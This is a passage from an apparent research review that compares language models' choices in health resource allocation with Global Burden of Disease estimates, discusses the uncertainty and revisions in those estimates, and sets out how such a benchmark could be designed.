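In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) test models on childhood lead poisoning, using a reference closer to disease burden. Lead exposure is the tenth largest risk factor in GBD 2023. They asked models to distribute 1,000 blood test kits among the neighbourhoods of each of three cities, Chicago, New York and Washington, D.C. They told the models to research four criteria: the number of untested children, past lead exposure, the rate of high blood lead per 1,000 tests, and the share of residents with public health insurance.

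The researchers tested ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 in two modes each and Gemini 2.5 Flash in one. They identified three priority areas in each of three cities and counted how many were among a model's top three choices for that city. ChatGPT 5's "deep research" mode did best, with six of the nine, or 0.66. Gemini found two. The average across the five set-ups was 0.46. The models did better than random choice, which would have found about one area, but on average they missed more than half of the areas that the researchers considered most in need.

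Longer research did not reliably find more areas. Claude's faster mode took less than three minutes on average and found five areas, the same number that ChatGPT's agent mode found in 23 minutes.

None of the set-ups ranked West Englewood among the top three areas in Chicago, although the researchers gave it a priority score of 9.94 out of 10. In Washington, one postal area has almost twice the lead prevalence of any other, but Gemini and Claude's deep research mode left it out of their top three.

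Afane and colleagues report that the models often used outdated figures and relied on articles that called neighbourhoods vulnerable without giving any data. Four of the five set-ups ranked Mott Haven, or the larger area of the Bronx that includes it, among the top three in New York, although lead prevalence there is far lower than in the priority areas. The researchers conclude that the models gave stories about neighbourhoods more weight than the numbers.

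That resembles what the frequency hypothesis predicts, since a place's reputation seems to have influenced the models more than its measured risk. But the researchers did not count how much text describes each neighbourhood. The models also searched the web as they worked, so the misleading articles may have come from the search rather than the training corpus. A model with good priorities could still make this mistake if its search turned up bad sources.

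The reference ranking also has weaknesses. The researchers devised the priority score themselves. It gives half its weight to lead prevalence and also counts the percentage of untested children and the share of residents with public insurance. The paper gives two different rules for calculating the insurance weight. However, the researchers say past lead data point to the same areas.

The researchers also prompted the models about the number of untested children but scored them on the percentage, which could explain some of the errors. Suppose one area has 20,000 untested children, of whom 2% have high blood lead, and another has 5,000, of whom 5% do. The first area has more affected children (400 versus 250), although the second has a higher rate. The researchers criticise several models for favouring populous areas of Washington with moderate lead prevalence, but some of those choices may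 have been right given the wording of the prompt and the logic of a DALY count.

### Dividing a national budget

Asking a model to divide a budget shows how much more weight it gives one item than another. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. The prompt listed 72 items in 12 areas, and each model answered six times for each country. They compared the average allocations with approximate figures for actual spending from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

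On average, the models gave health 18.6% of the money, compared with about 27.5% in reality. They gave pensions about a third of their real share, employment twice its real share, and housing more than four times its real share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán argue that the models reflect public debate, in which the housing crisis and youth unemployment are far more prominent than pensions or routine health spending.

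This is the frequency hypothesis applied to budgets, but the study does not test it, because the researchers did not measure how much people write about each area. They also listed the housing crisis and a youth unemployment rate of about 28% among Spain's main challenges in their prompt for that country, and mentioned housing shortages in their prompt for Germany. A model that gave extra money to housing may therefore have been responding to the prompt.

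Another possible explanation is the number of items listed for each area. Health had 11 of the 72 items, housing had seven and pensions had five. The table shows the share each area would receive if a model gave every item the same amount.

| Area | Items in the list | Share if all 72 items got the same | Models' average | Real spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 5 | 6.9% | 15.3% (Spain) | 40–45% |
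| Health | 11 | 15.3% | 18.6% | 27.5% |
| Employment | 7 | 9.7% | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| Housing | 7 | 9.7% | 8.7% | 2% |
| Family | 6 | 8.3% | 5.9% | 9% |

For pensions, health and housing, the models' averages lie between the equal split and real spending, but closer to the equal split. Much of the apparent preference for housing could therefore come from a tendency to give every item on a list something. Employment, however, received more than it does in either the equal split or real spending, which fits the mention of youth unemployment in the Spanish prompt.

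The shortfall in health also depends on which areas are compared. The models' budget had to cover education, justice, the environment and migration as well, whereas the reference figures consist almost entirely of pensions, health, family support, unemployment, disability and housing. Across only the five areas in the table, health receives 31% of the models' money and 32% of real spending, which suggests that the models did not undervalue health relative to the other four.

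Actual government spending does not measure burden. Governments pay pensions, for example, because of promises they made decades ago. Matching the OECD figures exactly would show that a model can reproduce how governments spend, but not that it can identify which problems do the most harm.

How the list groups diseases matters for any future test that has models divide money among them. If the list used Level 3 causes, which include many separate cancers, a model that gave each entry a similar amount would give cancers a large total and could seem to emphasize cancer, as the research literature does. A researcher could check for this by giving the same model a list in which cancer is a single entry.

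### Equal shares, need and blame

Other research suggests that models tend to divide things equally. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 invented cases of patients with rare diseases. Each case required a choice between two medically defensible actions that served different ethical values. The values were respect for the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice, meaning fairness in how care and resources are shared.

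All 11 models favoured justice over the other values. The researchers then divided the just actions into four types: helping those in greatest need, correcting a disadvantage, sharing resources equally, and doing the most good in total. The models overwhelmingly preferred equal sharing to distribution by need. This matters for a comparison with burden because DALYs measure need. A model that gave every disease the same amount would depart from burden even if its DALY figures were perfect and it was unaffected by how much people had written about each disease.

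Models favoured justice when a committee made the decision, but moved towards the patient's benefit when clinicians decided and towards the patient's wishes when patients did. Committees decided about 60% of the cases that the researchers could classify, which probably explains part of the overall preference for justice. A model could likewise set different priorities when told to answer as a health minister than when told to answer as a doctor.

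Models sometimes split money unequally. For *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) wrote 600 requests for help with medical costs, rent or education. Fourteen models rated the requests, ranked them or divided $10,000 among several of them. The requests differed in the race and gender suggested by the applicant's name, and in the reason for the hardship. For example, one applicant for rent money had been laid off after months of weak sales, another had quit hoping to find better work, and a third had lost a job because of drinking. Some applicants with a drinking problem said they had started treatment.

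When requests differed only in the applicants' names, models overwhelmingly gave everyone the same amount, which is reasonable because the needs were identical. When Lukk made the comparison less obvious by also varying the applicants' circumstances, racial gaps averaged $121, compared with $36 when only the names differed. The reason for the hardship had roughly ten times the effect of race or gender. Models gave more to people whose troubles came from outside causes than to people who seemed to have brought them on themselves. This held across models and the three ways of asking, and it matches surveys of whom the public considers deserving.

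A DALY counts the same whoever is to blame for it. If models judge diseases as they judge applicants, they might give too little weight to the harm from smoking or high alcohol use. This is only a possibility, because Lukk tested requests from individuals, not choices between diseases. This error would also differ from the one the frequency hypothesis predicts, because it would depend more on what the text says than on how much of it there is. People write a great deal about smoking, and a model could learn from that writing that smokers are partly responsible for their illness.

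### Firm answers where people disagree

Models also tend to choose firmly where people hesitate. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several models to decide which patient should receive a donated kidney. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when offered an option such as tossing a coin. They also differed sharply from people in how they weighed the patients' characteristics. A small amount of further training on human choices often brought the models closer to people on both counts.

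Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, found that models were similarly firm in clinical decisions. They gave 50 dilemmas to 25 American physicians and 12 models, and asked each model about every case ten times. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

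Zhao and colleagues report a uniform preference for justice, but Chandak and colleagues found that the models' values varied a good deal and that most fell within the range of the physicians' values. One possible reason is that Chandak and colleagues' prompts told the model to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient, a role in which Zhao and colleagues would also expect less emphasis on justice.

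Both studies compare options for individual patients, not the importance of different diseases, but they suggest caution about how firmly a model states its priorities. For example, the burdens of congenital anomalies and malaria are too close to rank with confidence. A model that chose the same one every time might not have a good reason for it, and a ranking would hide how close the two are.

### Does a recent example change a model's estimate?

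*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test of whether models show the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The researchers describe an event and ask the model how probable an outcome is, on an 11-step scale from 0% to 100%. They then ask again after adding a recent example of that outcome. The difference between the two answers measures the example's effect.

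*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a large set of paired questions from that benchmark. In one sample pair, a company plans to launch environmentally friendly cleaning products, and the model estimates the chance of success. The second version adds that a competitor has recently succeeded with a similar line. The pair is built like an availability test, but the paper says that its benchmark does not cover the availability heuristic and reports no separate result for it.

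The paper reports an average over 30 kinds of bias in judgment. With the biasing information present, answers fell by 2.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B, 4.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 7.7 for Llama-3.3-70B. This average could hide an availability effect of almost any size, because some kinds of information raise estimates and others lower them. For example, if a success story raised one estimate by 20 points and an unrelated cue lowered another by 20, the average change would be zero.

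Huang and colleagues also tested an instruction to think carefully and use only objective facts. For biases in judgment, the share of answers that matched the unbiased version fell by 4.4 percentage points. Explaining the bias to students did not help them either in the study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, although the two experiments used very different tasks.

Even a clear result from this kind of test could be hard to interpret. A competitor's success is evidence that such products can sell, so a model that raises its estimate may be reasoning well. To avoid this problem, a researcher could ask a model how many people die of stroke each year, with and without a moving account of one patient who died of it. One more death makes no practical difference to the true figure, so a consistent shift in the estimates would be an error.

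Such an experiment would show only the effect of text in the prompt. The frequency hypothesis is about text in a model's training data, which may have appeared there perhaps millions of times. A story in the prompt might have no effect on a model that still overrates cancer because of its training data. The reverse is also possible. The effect of the prompt matters more when a model searches the web before answering, as in the lead study.

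Researchers have also given models questionnaires about risk. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models were far more concerned than people about health and safety risks and about moral risks. The models were also very reluctant to take many other risks, such as those of extreme sports, but often rated the danger lower than people did. A model's choices may therefore not match its own estimates of danger. The questionnaires compare models with people rather than with accident or death rates, so they cannot show whose level of concern better matches the actual risks.

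### Which results bear on burden

The study on lead is the most directly relevant to disease burden, because it compared models' choices with a ranking built largely on measured harm. It covers one risk factor in three American cities. The researchers asked the models for a decision but did not separately ask for each neighbourhood's lead rates, so the models' errors could come from wrong figures, from poor use of correct ones, or from the difference between the prompt and the score.

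The studies of rare diseases and requests for money give indirect evidence about how models weigh disease burden. They suggest that models tend to share equally and to give less to people who seem to be at fault. Either habit could make a model's health budget depart from DALYs, whatever the model had read. If a model split a budget equally among ten diseases, each would get 10%, even if one caused half of the burden. The result would resemble the compression in people's estimates of deaths, but it would come from an idea of fairness rather than uncertainty about the figures.

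The other results do not show how models weigh one disease against another. Garry et al. and Song et al. chose the subject in advance, and Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán compared budgets with government spending. The kidney and clinical studies compared models with people, and CogBias mostly compared a model's answers to slightly different versions of the same question. No study measured how much has been written about the options that models chose between, so none tested whether models put a health problem first because people write about it more.

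## How uncertain are the burden estimates themselves?

Scoring a language model against the GBD treats the GBD's figures as the right answers, though they come from statistical models, many of which are fitted to sparse data. The GBD publishes an uncertainty interval with each figure, but the interval covers only some of the ways the figure could be wrong. Past revisions and disputes show that the errors the interval leaves out can be larger than the ones it covers.

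### What an uncertainty interval covers

Each interval comes from 250 repeated calculations, called draws, in which researchers vary inputs such as case numbers and disability weights. The previous round used 500 draws, and simulations showed that halving the number made little difference.

The uncertainty intervals are much wider for disability than for death. GBD 2023 estimates 1.81 billion years of life lost worldwide (1.78–1.84 billion, less than 2% either way) and 990 million years lived with disability (756 million to 1.28 billion, roughly a quarter either way). DALY rankings are therefore least secure for conditions that people live with for a long time.

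The size of a burden can be uncertain even when the estimate of its change is fairly precise. The uncertainty interval for low back pain in 2023 is 49.7 to 95.1 million DALYs, but the interval for its growth since 2010 is only 18.6% to 21.7%. If the disability weight for back pain is too high, it inflates the figures for both years by the same proportion, so the percentage growth is unaffected.

The GBD also publishes uncertainty intervals for the ranks of risk factors. High blood pressure and particulate air pollution are each either first or second. High body-mass index ranks sixth but could be anywhere from third to tenth, and a diet high in sodium ranks 18th but could be anywhere from eighth to 41st. Lack of access to a handwashing facility ranks 24th, and the interval for its share of DALYs runs from −0.3% to 1.9%, so the data are consistent with it causing no burden.

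The intervals leave out errors that all 250 draws share. Every draw uses the same list of causes, descriptions of health states and decisions about which studies to include. If one of those choices is wrong, all the draws are wrong in the same direction, so even a narrow interval can miss the true value.

For most risk factors, the uncertainty interval allows for disagreement between studies about how dangerous the risk is. The GBD researchers left this disagreement out of the intervals for tobacco, because the wide intervals it produced in the previous round had raised concerns about how policymakers would read them. Smoking's interval (4.8–7.1% of all DALYs) is therefore not comparable with that of high body-mass index (2.5–7.0%), and the difference in width is weak evidence of which risk researchers understand better.

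### Countries that do not register deaths

WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) describes data collection as often fragmented, incomplete or inconsistent, particularly in low-income countries. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* explains how the GBD estimates deaths for every country, year, sex and age group, even where nobody has recorded any causes of death.

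Where doctors do not certify deaths, researchers can infer the likely cause by interviewing relatives about the symptoms before death, a method called verbal autopsy. Many death certificates contain what the GBD calls garbage codes, such as "heart failure", which do not identify the underlying cause, so researchers reassign those deaths to more specific causes. The GBD researchers discard a source for a given place and year if it covers less than half of the deaths, or if more than half of its deaths have seriously uninformative codes. GBD 2023 excluded 283 country-years of data for these reasons.

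Researchers then scale up the remaining records:

deaths from a cause = estimated deaths from all causes × the cause's share of recorded deaths

Suppose a country has 100,000 deaths a year and registers 60,000 of them, of which 20% are from stroke. Applying that 20% to all deaths gives 20,000 stroke deaths. If the unregistered deaths are mostly in villages and only 10% of them are from stroke, the true number is 12,000 + 4,000 = 16,000, and the estimate is 25% too high.

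Statistical models fill the remaining gaps. For 214 of the 292 causes, a program called CODEm fits many models that predict death rates from other facts about a country, tests each one on held-back data, and combines the predictions of those that do well. Combining them brings some of the disagreement between models into the uncertainty interval. But the test cannot show how well the predictions work in places with no data, because there is nothing there to check them against.

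Data for recent years are also sparse. The GBD team received death registration data from 83 countries for 2020, 67 for 2021 and 38 for 2022. The figures for 2023 therefore depend heavily on data from earlier years.

Estimated deaths can differ greatly from recorded deaths, even for a disease that governments watched as closely as COVID-19. According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), there was nearly one additional death for every reported COVID-19 death in 2020, and about nine by 2023, largely because countries had cut back on testing. WHO estimates that 3.3 million more people died in 2023 than expected without the pandemic, but attributes only 0.9 million deaths directly to the virus. With only those deaths counted, COVID-19 ranks 14th among causes of death. With all the excess deaths counted, it would rank fourth, ahead of lower respiratory infections.

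### Two organisations, one year

WHO publishes its own Global Health Estimates (GHE), and its October 2026 release covers the same year as GBD 2023. The table compares deaths in 2023 for the causes with figures from both sources.

| Cause | GHE, million deaths | GBD 2023, million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 9.5 | 8.9 (8.0–9.7) |
| Stroke | 6.8 | 6.8 (6.1–7.5) |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 | 3.4 (3.0–4.1) |
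| Lower respiratory infections | 2.7 | 2.5 (2.2–2.8) |
| COVID-19 | 0.9 | 0.80 (0.72–0.86) |
| All causes | 61 | 60.0 (59.0–61.2) |

The two organisations rank the causes in the same order, and the WHO figure lies within the GBD's interval for every cause except COVID-19. The gap of 0.6 million for heart disease is proportionally small but nearly as large as the GBD's estimate of all malaria deaths.

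WHO and the GBD agree less about HIV/AIDS. WHO estimates that deaths fell by 62% between 2000 and 2023, while the GBD estimates a fall of 44% (37–51%), from 1.49 million to 833,000. A 62% fall from the GBD's figure for 2000 would have left about 570,000 deaths in 2023.

Agreement between the WHO and GBD figures is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements. WHO draws on national death registration and on estimates from its own programmes and other UN bodies, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). The GBD uses many of the same death registers, and in earlier rounds WHO took some of its inputs from the GBD. An error in a shared source would appear in both sets of figures. The table also covers only deaths, which are easier to count than disability.

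The organisations have disagreed far more in the past. For 2010, WHO estimated 655,000 malaria deaths, with a range of 537,000 to 907,000. *Global malaria mortality between 1980 and 2010* (Murray, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2012) estimated 1.24 million, with a range of 929,000 to 1.69 million. The ranges did not overlap, so at least one was too narrow.

Much of the disagreement was about older children and adults in Africa. Murray and colleagues attributed 435,000 deaths to malaria among Africans aged five or over, many more than earlier studies had. Critics objected that people who live where malaria is common usually acquire some immunity in childhood, and that verbal autopsies cannot reliably distinguish malaria from other fevers. The gap between the WHO and GBD estimates has since narrowed. For 2023, WHO's malaria programme estimates about 600,000 deaths and the GBD 670,000. But the GBD's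 interval now runs from 261,000 to 1.26 million, which reflects the limits of the data better than the 2010 ranges did.

### When a new round changes the answer

Each organisation also revises its own figures. In 2024, WHO ranked COVID-19 as the second leading cause of death in 2021. Anderson (2026) reports in *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World's Top 10 Causes Of Death* that WHO's new round of estimates ranks the disease first for that year, with 9.4 million deaths.

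Estimates for risk factors can change much more. GBD researchers attributed about 25,000 deaths a year to diets high in red meat in the 2017 round and 896,000 in the 2019 round. Stanton, Leroy and colleagues (2022) questioned the increase in a letter to *The Lancet*, *36-fold higher estimate of deaths attributable to red meat intake in GBD 2019*. The estimate rose mainly because the GBD researchers had linked red meat to more diseases and lowered the intake they considered safest from 22.5 grams a day to zero.

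The choice of safest intake matters because attributable burden includes only the harm from exposure above that level. Someone who eats 30 grams of red meat a day is 7.5 grams above the old level of 22.5 grams and 30 grams above the new level of zero, so their excess exposure quadruples without any change in diet. People who eat some red meat, but no more than 22.5 grams a day, had no excess exposure under the old level and have some under the new one.

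IHME researchers later reviewed the evidence again in *Health effects associated with consumption of unprocessed red meat* (Lescinsky, Afshin and colleagues, 2022). They found only weak evidence that eating unprocessed red meat raises the risk of several diseases, too weak to support firm dietary advice. Red meat is not among the 25 leading risk factors in GBD 2023, so a model that learned from GBD 2019 could rank it far too high by the current figures.

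Estimates of the burden from lead exposure have risen in each of the last two rounds. The 2019 round attributed 21.7 million DALYs to lead in 2019, and the 2021 round attributed about 33 million in 2021. GBD 2023 attributes 2.6% of all DALYs to lead, or about 73 million. Exposure was falling by 0.8% a year, so the increase came from changes in the methods. Earlier rounds counted lead's effect on heart disease only through blood pressure. GBD 2023 estimates the effect directly and applies the new method to past years, which gives about 60 million DALYs for 2010. Without the revisions, lead would rank around 25th among risk factors instead of tenth.

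Other researchers had already argued that the burden from lead was larger. *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) estimated that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart and circulatory disease in 2019, with a range of 2.3 to 8.3 million, compared with the GBD figure at the time of about 0.9 million. If a model had ranked lead well above its GBD position in 2022, a test based on the GBD would have marked the ranking as an error, even though the next GBD rounds partly supported it.

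### How bad is it to be deaf?

The disability weights are another source of error. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, introduced the method behind the current weights. They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and surveyed another 16,328 online. The statistical analysis infers how far apart two conditions are from how often respondents agree on which of two people is healthier:

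share who call A healthier than B = Φ(severity of B − severity of A)

The function Φ turns a difference of 0 into 50%, a difference of 1 into 84% and a difference of 2 into 98%. If 84% of respondents call a person with mild asthma healthier than a person with severe back pain, the two conditions are one unit apart. By comparing enough pairs, researchers can place all the conditions on a single line.

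The method treats agreement as evidence of a large difference, but people can also agree about a trivial one. Nearly everyone would call a person with a cold healthier than a person with the same cold and a sore toe. Comparisons between pairs also do not show how close any condition is to death, so the researchers need another question to convert positions on the line into weights between 0 and 1.

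Only the online survey asked respondents to compare health programmes for this purpose. If someone thinks that preventing 1,000 rapid deaths does as much good as preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong illness, the illness has a weight of 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2. More than 92% of the online respondents had gone beyond secondary school, compared with 1% of respondents in Tanzania.

Salomon and colleagues concluded that people in very different societies judge health in much the same way. Results from the online and Tanzanian surveys had a correlation of 0.89. Nord (2013), in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, objected that the researchers had overstated the agreement and that the meaning of "healthier" was unclear. A high correlation shows that two groups order and space the conditions similarly, but it would be just as high if one group considered every condition twice as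 bad as the other did.

Some of the new weights surprised specialists. Earlier rounds had given blindness a weight of about 0.6, and the new surveys gave it 0.195. *Disability weights for vision disorders in Global Burden of Disease study* (Taylor, Jonas and colleagues, 2013) challenged this change. The GBD team generally answers such criticism by saying that the weights measure loss of health, not loss of well-being. People who go blind may also lose their job or their independence, but on this view those losses are not part of the burden of disease. The answer is consistent, but it means that a model could rank blindness higher than the GBD does because the model counts consequences that the DALY deliberately excludes.

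The wording of the descriptions also matters. Complete hearing loss first received a weight of 0.033. For *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (2015), Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues added surveys from four European countries and rewrote some descriptions. The new description of hearing loss mentioned difficulty in communicating and its emotional effects, and the weight rose to 0.215. The weight for blindness barely changed, at 0.187, so blindness went from being rated about six times as bad as deafness to slightly less bad.

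The intervals include the statistical uncertainty in each disability weight, but not how the weight would change if respondents read a different description. Changes much smaller than the change for deafness can alter the DALY ranking. If the weights for low back pain were a quarter lower, its burden would fall from 70.4 to 52.8 million DALYs, and it would drop from ninth place to 14th.

### What counts as a mental disorder

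The estimated burden of a disease also depends on which conditions are counted as part of it. The GBD counts suicide as an injury, dementia and migraine as neurological disorders, and most chronic pain as a musculoskeletal disorder. Vigo, Thornicroft and Atun (2016), in *Estimating the true global burden of mental illness*, argued that this classification leaves out much of the harm from mental illness. They counted self-harm, parts of the neurological and chronic pain categories, and personality disorders as mental illness. They estimated that mental illness then accounted for 13.0% of DALYs and 32.4% of years lived with disability, compared with 7.1% and 21.2% under the usual definitions.

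Arias, Saxena and Verguet (2022) took a similarly broad view in *Quantifying the global burden of mental disorders and their economic value*. They estimated 418 million DALYs for 2019, or 16% of the world total, compared with the GBD's 125 million, or 4.9%. The gap is far larger than sampling error could explain.

Both sets of boundaries have a rationale. The GBD assigns each death to one underlying cause so that the causes add up to the total, which means a suicide cannot count under both self-harm and depression. But many people who kill themselves have a mental disorder, and a health minister deciding how much to spend on psychiatry would reasonably want to include those deaths. In GBD 2023, self-harm, dementia and headache disorders together cause 120 million DALYs. Moving all three into the mental disorders group would go further than Vigo and colleagues did, but that change in classification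 alone would add more DALYs to the group than depression and anxiety together cause.

These differences matter when a test asks about "mental health" in general. If a model ranks it near the top, the ranking might be too high because the topic is fashionable, or it might reflect the broad definition that many psychiatrists prefer. A question about "depressive disorders" is less ambiguous, though the ranking might still count suicides caused by depression.

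### How many people does dirty air kill?

Estimates for air pollution depend mainly on the curve that relates exposure to the risk of death. Most long-term studies of outdoor pollution took place in Europe and North America, where the air is relatively clean. To estimate the risk in heavily polluted cities, earlier GBD rounds combined those studies with evidence on smoking, second-hand smoke and indoor cooking fires, which expose people to much higher doses of fine particles.

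*Global estimates of mortality associated with long-term exposure to outdoor fine particulate matter* (Burnett, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used only studies of outdoor air, including one from China, and estimated 8.9 million deaths in 2015 (7.5–10.3 million). The GBD's curve gave 4.0 million (3.3–4.8 million) for the same year, and, as with malaria in 2010, the ranges do not overlap.

The gap of 4.9 million deaths comes from the choice of diseases and the shape of the curve. Burnett and colleagues counted deaths from almost all diseases, whereas the GBD counted only those from a few diseases with well-established links to pollution. When Burnett and colleagues restricted their calculation to the same few diseases, their total fell to 6.9 million. The choice of diseases therefore accounts for about 2 million of the gap, and the shape of the curve for the other 2.9 million.

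In *Global mortality from outdoor fine particle pollution generated by fossil fuel combustion*, Vohra, Vodonos and colleagues (2021) attributed a still higher number of deaths, 10.2 million in 2012, to particles from fossil fuels alone. Their interval runs from −47 million to 17 million. The lower end is implausible, since it would mean that pollution saves tens of millions of lives a year, but the width of the interval shows how little evidence the underlying studies provide about very high levels of pollution.

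The GBD also revises its own estimate. GBD 2023 adds dementia to the diseases it attributes to particulate pollution, which raises pollution's estimated burden even if the air stays the same. Particulate pollution already ranks first or second among risk factors, so higher estimates would hardly change its position. The dispute therefore matters more for testing models' estimates of deaths than for testing how they rank risks.

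### Different rankings from the same figures

Even if every estimate were exact, the ranking would depend on how causes are grouped. Stroke is the second leading cause of death in GBD 2023, with 6.79 million deaths. Level 4 splits it into ischaemic stroke (3.28 million), bleeding within the brain (3.16 million) and bleeding around it (0.36 million). Each of these kills fewer people than chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, 3.43 million), which would rank second if the list split stroke but not COPD.

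WHO and the GBD divide up some causes differently. WHO lists complications of preterm birth separately, and they ranked 16th among causes of death in 2021. The GBD's Level 3 list includes them in neonatal disorders, the second largest cause of DALYs. WHO also ranks COVID-19 14th for 2023 and the GBD ranks it 20th, although their death counts differ by only about 0.1 million. WHO distinguishes just over 160 diseases and injuries and the GBD 375, so ranks in the two lists are not strictly comparable.

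Rankings also depend on whether causes are compared by total burden or by age-standardised rate. Researchers calculate the standardised rate by applying the rate at each age to a fixed standard population, so that a country does not look unhealthier merely because its people are older. Worldwide, ischaemic heart disease caused the loss of 183 million years of life in 2023, and neonatal disorders 146 million. But neonatal disorders come first by age-standardised rate, with about 2,400 years lost per 100,000 people compared with 2,020 for heart disease. Deaths among newborns count for more in this measure because the standard population has a larger share of newborns than the actual world population did in 2023.

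The order of depression and anxiety also depends on the measure used. Depressive disorders cause slightly more DALYs in total (56.0 million compared with 55.4 million), but anxiety disorders have the higher age-standardised rate (677 compared with 666 per 100,000).

Age-standardising can reverse a trend. Deaths from ischaemic heart disease rose by 42% between 2000 and 2023, while the age-standardised death rate fell by 29%. The number of deaths rose despite the lower rate because the world's population grew and aged. The same table could therefore support a model's answer that heart disease is a growing problem or a shrinking one.

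### Little research, little data

The errors described so far add noise to the benchmark, and most have no obvious connection with how much people write about a disease. But the GBD depends partly on published research, so how much scientists study a disease can affect how well the GBD measures its burden.

Attention first affects which causes the GBD counts. Its scientific council considers data availability when deciding whether to add a cause. GBD 2023 reports separately on ulcerative colitis, Crohn's disease and thyroid diseases for the first time. Illnesses without enough data stay in residual groups such as "other neglected tropical diseases", which killed about 26,000 people in 2023 (13,000–48,000). The GBD does not break these deaths down by disease, so a test based on its list of causes would leave such diseases out.

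Research also adds to the burden attributed to risk factors, because the GBD includes a link between a risk and a disease only when studies support it. GBD 2023 added 50 links and removed two. Until this round, the GBD had not linked any risk factor to schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, which meant only that it had not yet accepted evidence of a link. The researchers updated 85 literature reviews for GBD 2023, and they prioritized them partly by how much literature there was. A risk that few people study therefore tends to have fewer links, and so a smaller attributable burden, than an equally harmful risk that many people study.

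Sparse data can make a disease's burden look too small or too large. If most doctors can't recognise a disease, they will record its deaths under other causes, and models will underestimate its burden. But scientists often study a rare infection where it is most common, and a model that applies their results to a whole country will overestimate the burden.

The uncertainty intervals only partly reflect these problems. The table shows the intervals for deaths in 2023 and the ratio of each interval's upper end to its lower end.

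| Cause | Deaths in 2023, thousands | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 8,906 (8,044–9,660) | 1.2 |
| Leukaemia | 342 (307–382) | 1.2 |
| HIV/AIDS | 833 (727–959) | 1.3 |
| Dengue | 53 (25–109) | 4.3 |
| Measles | 144 (59–255) | 4.4 |
| Malaria | 670 (261–1,258) | 4.8 |
| Syphilis | 77 (30–148) | 5.0 |
| Schistosomiasis | 13.5 (12.3–14.8) | 1.2 |

Most of the wide intervals are for infections that kill people in countries with poor death registration. Malaria has a wide interval even though scientists have studied it intensively, so a lack of research is not the only reason for uncertainty. HIV/AIDS also kills mostly in poorer countries, but its interval is narrow, perhaps because decades of funding have paid for surveys and testing there.

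The estimate for schistosomiasis is the most worrying. The parasite damages organs over many years, so the deaths it causes may look like deaths from liver disease or bladder cancer. WHO has in the past cited estimates as high as 200,000 deaths a year, about 15 times the GBD figure. Yet the GBD's uncertainty interval is as narrow, relative to the estimate, as its interval for heart disease. The interval probably reflects how consistent the recorded deaths are rather than how many deaths the records miss.

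If the GBD does underestimate neglected diseases, the mismatch between research and burden is larger than studies such as Schmallenbach and colleagues' found, because they used GBD figures to measure need. The same error would inflate the benchmark score of a language model that relied on how much people write about each disease. Suppose two diseases each cause 10 million DALYs, but the GBD estimates only 6 million for the one that scientists have neglected. A model that ranked the diseases by number of papers would put the well-studied one first, and the benchmark would count this as correct. Detecting the mistake would require new data on the neglected disease, from sources that do not depend on how much scientists have already published about it. Better statistics on the model's answers would not reveal it.

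## How should the match be measured, and how large must a mismatch be to count?

Researchers could compare a language model's ranking of diseases with the GBD's by borrowing most of their methods from recent experiments in which models ranked people, chose between values or estimated numbers. Interpreting the result would be harder. A model can depart from the GBD ranking because its answers are erratic, because the GBD is wrong, or because it gives extra weight to diseases that people write about a lot. Only the last of these would support the frequency hypothesis.

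### Fixing the list and the questions

The researcher first has to choose the causes, population, year and unit, for example 40 Level 3 causes worldwide in 2023, measured in DALYs. The choice of unit can change a cause's rank. Dementia ranks fifth among causes of death in WHO's figures for 2023, but 23rd among causes of DALYs in the GBD's.

More tends to be written about diseases with a large burden, which makes the effects of burden and attention hard to separate. If burden and attention had a correlation of 0.9 across the list, the researcher would need about five times as many causes to measure the effect of attention as precisely as with no correlation. At a correlation of 0.6, the researcher would need about 1.6 times as many. The researcher can lower the correlation by choosing both heavily and lightly covered diseases from each range of burden.

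It helps to publish these choices, and the smallest effect that would matter, before questioning any model. Jhang (2026) did this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, a study of biases in models' estimates. The data supported 11 of the 45 predictions, but only one of the effects exceeded Jhang's minimum. A test of health priorities needs a minimum too, because with thousands of answers even a trivial preference can be statistically significant.

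The researcher then asks about fact, importance and allocation in separate conversations, because a model that has just listed DALY figures might repeat their order when asked which problems are most important. Jhang avoided this by making each request in a new conversation.

The allocation question needs the most care, since a model may favour a disease because its remedies are cheap. One solution is to state that two programmes cost the same and would each prevent 10,000 DALYs, one from breast cancer and the other from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Judged by DALYs alone, the programmes are equally good. If a model consistently funds the breast cancer programme, something other than burden or cost-effectiveness is influencing it. That could be a reason it learned from its training text, rather than the amount of text about breast cancer.

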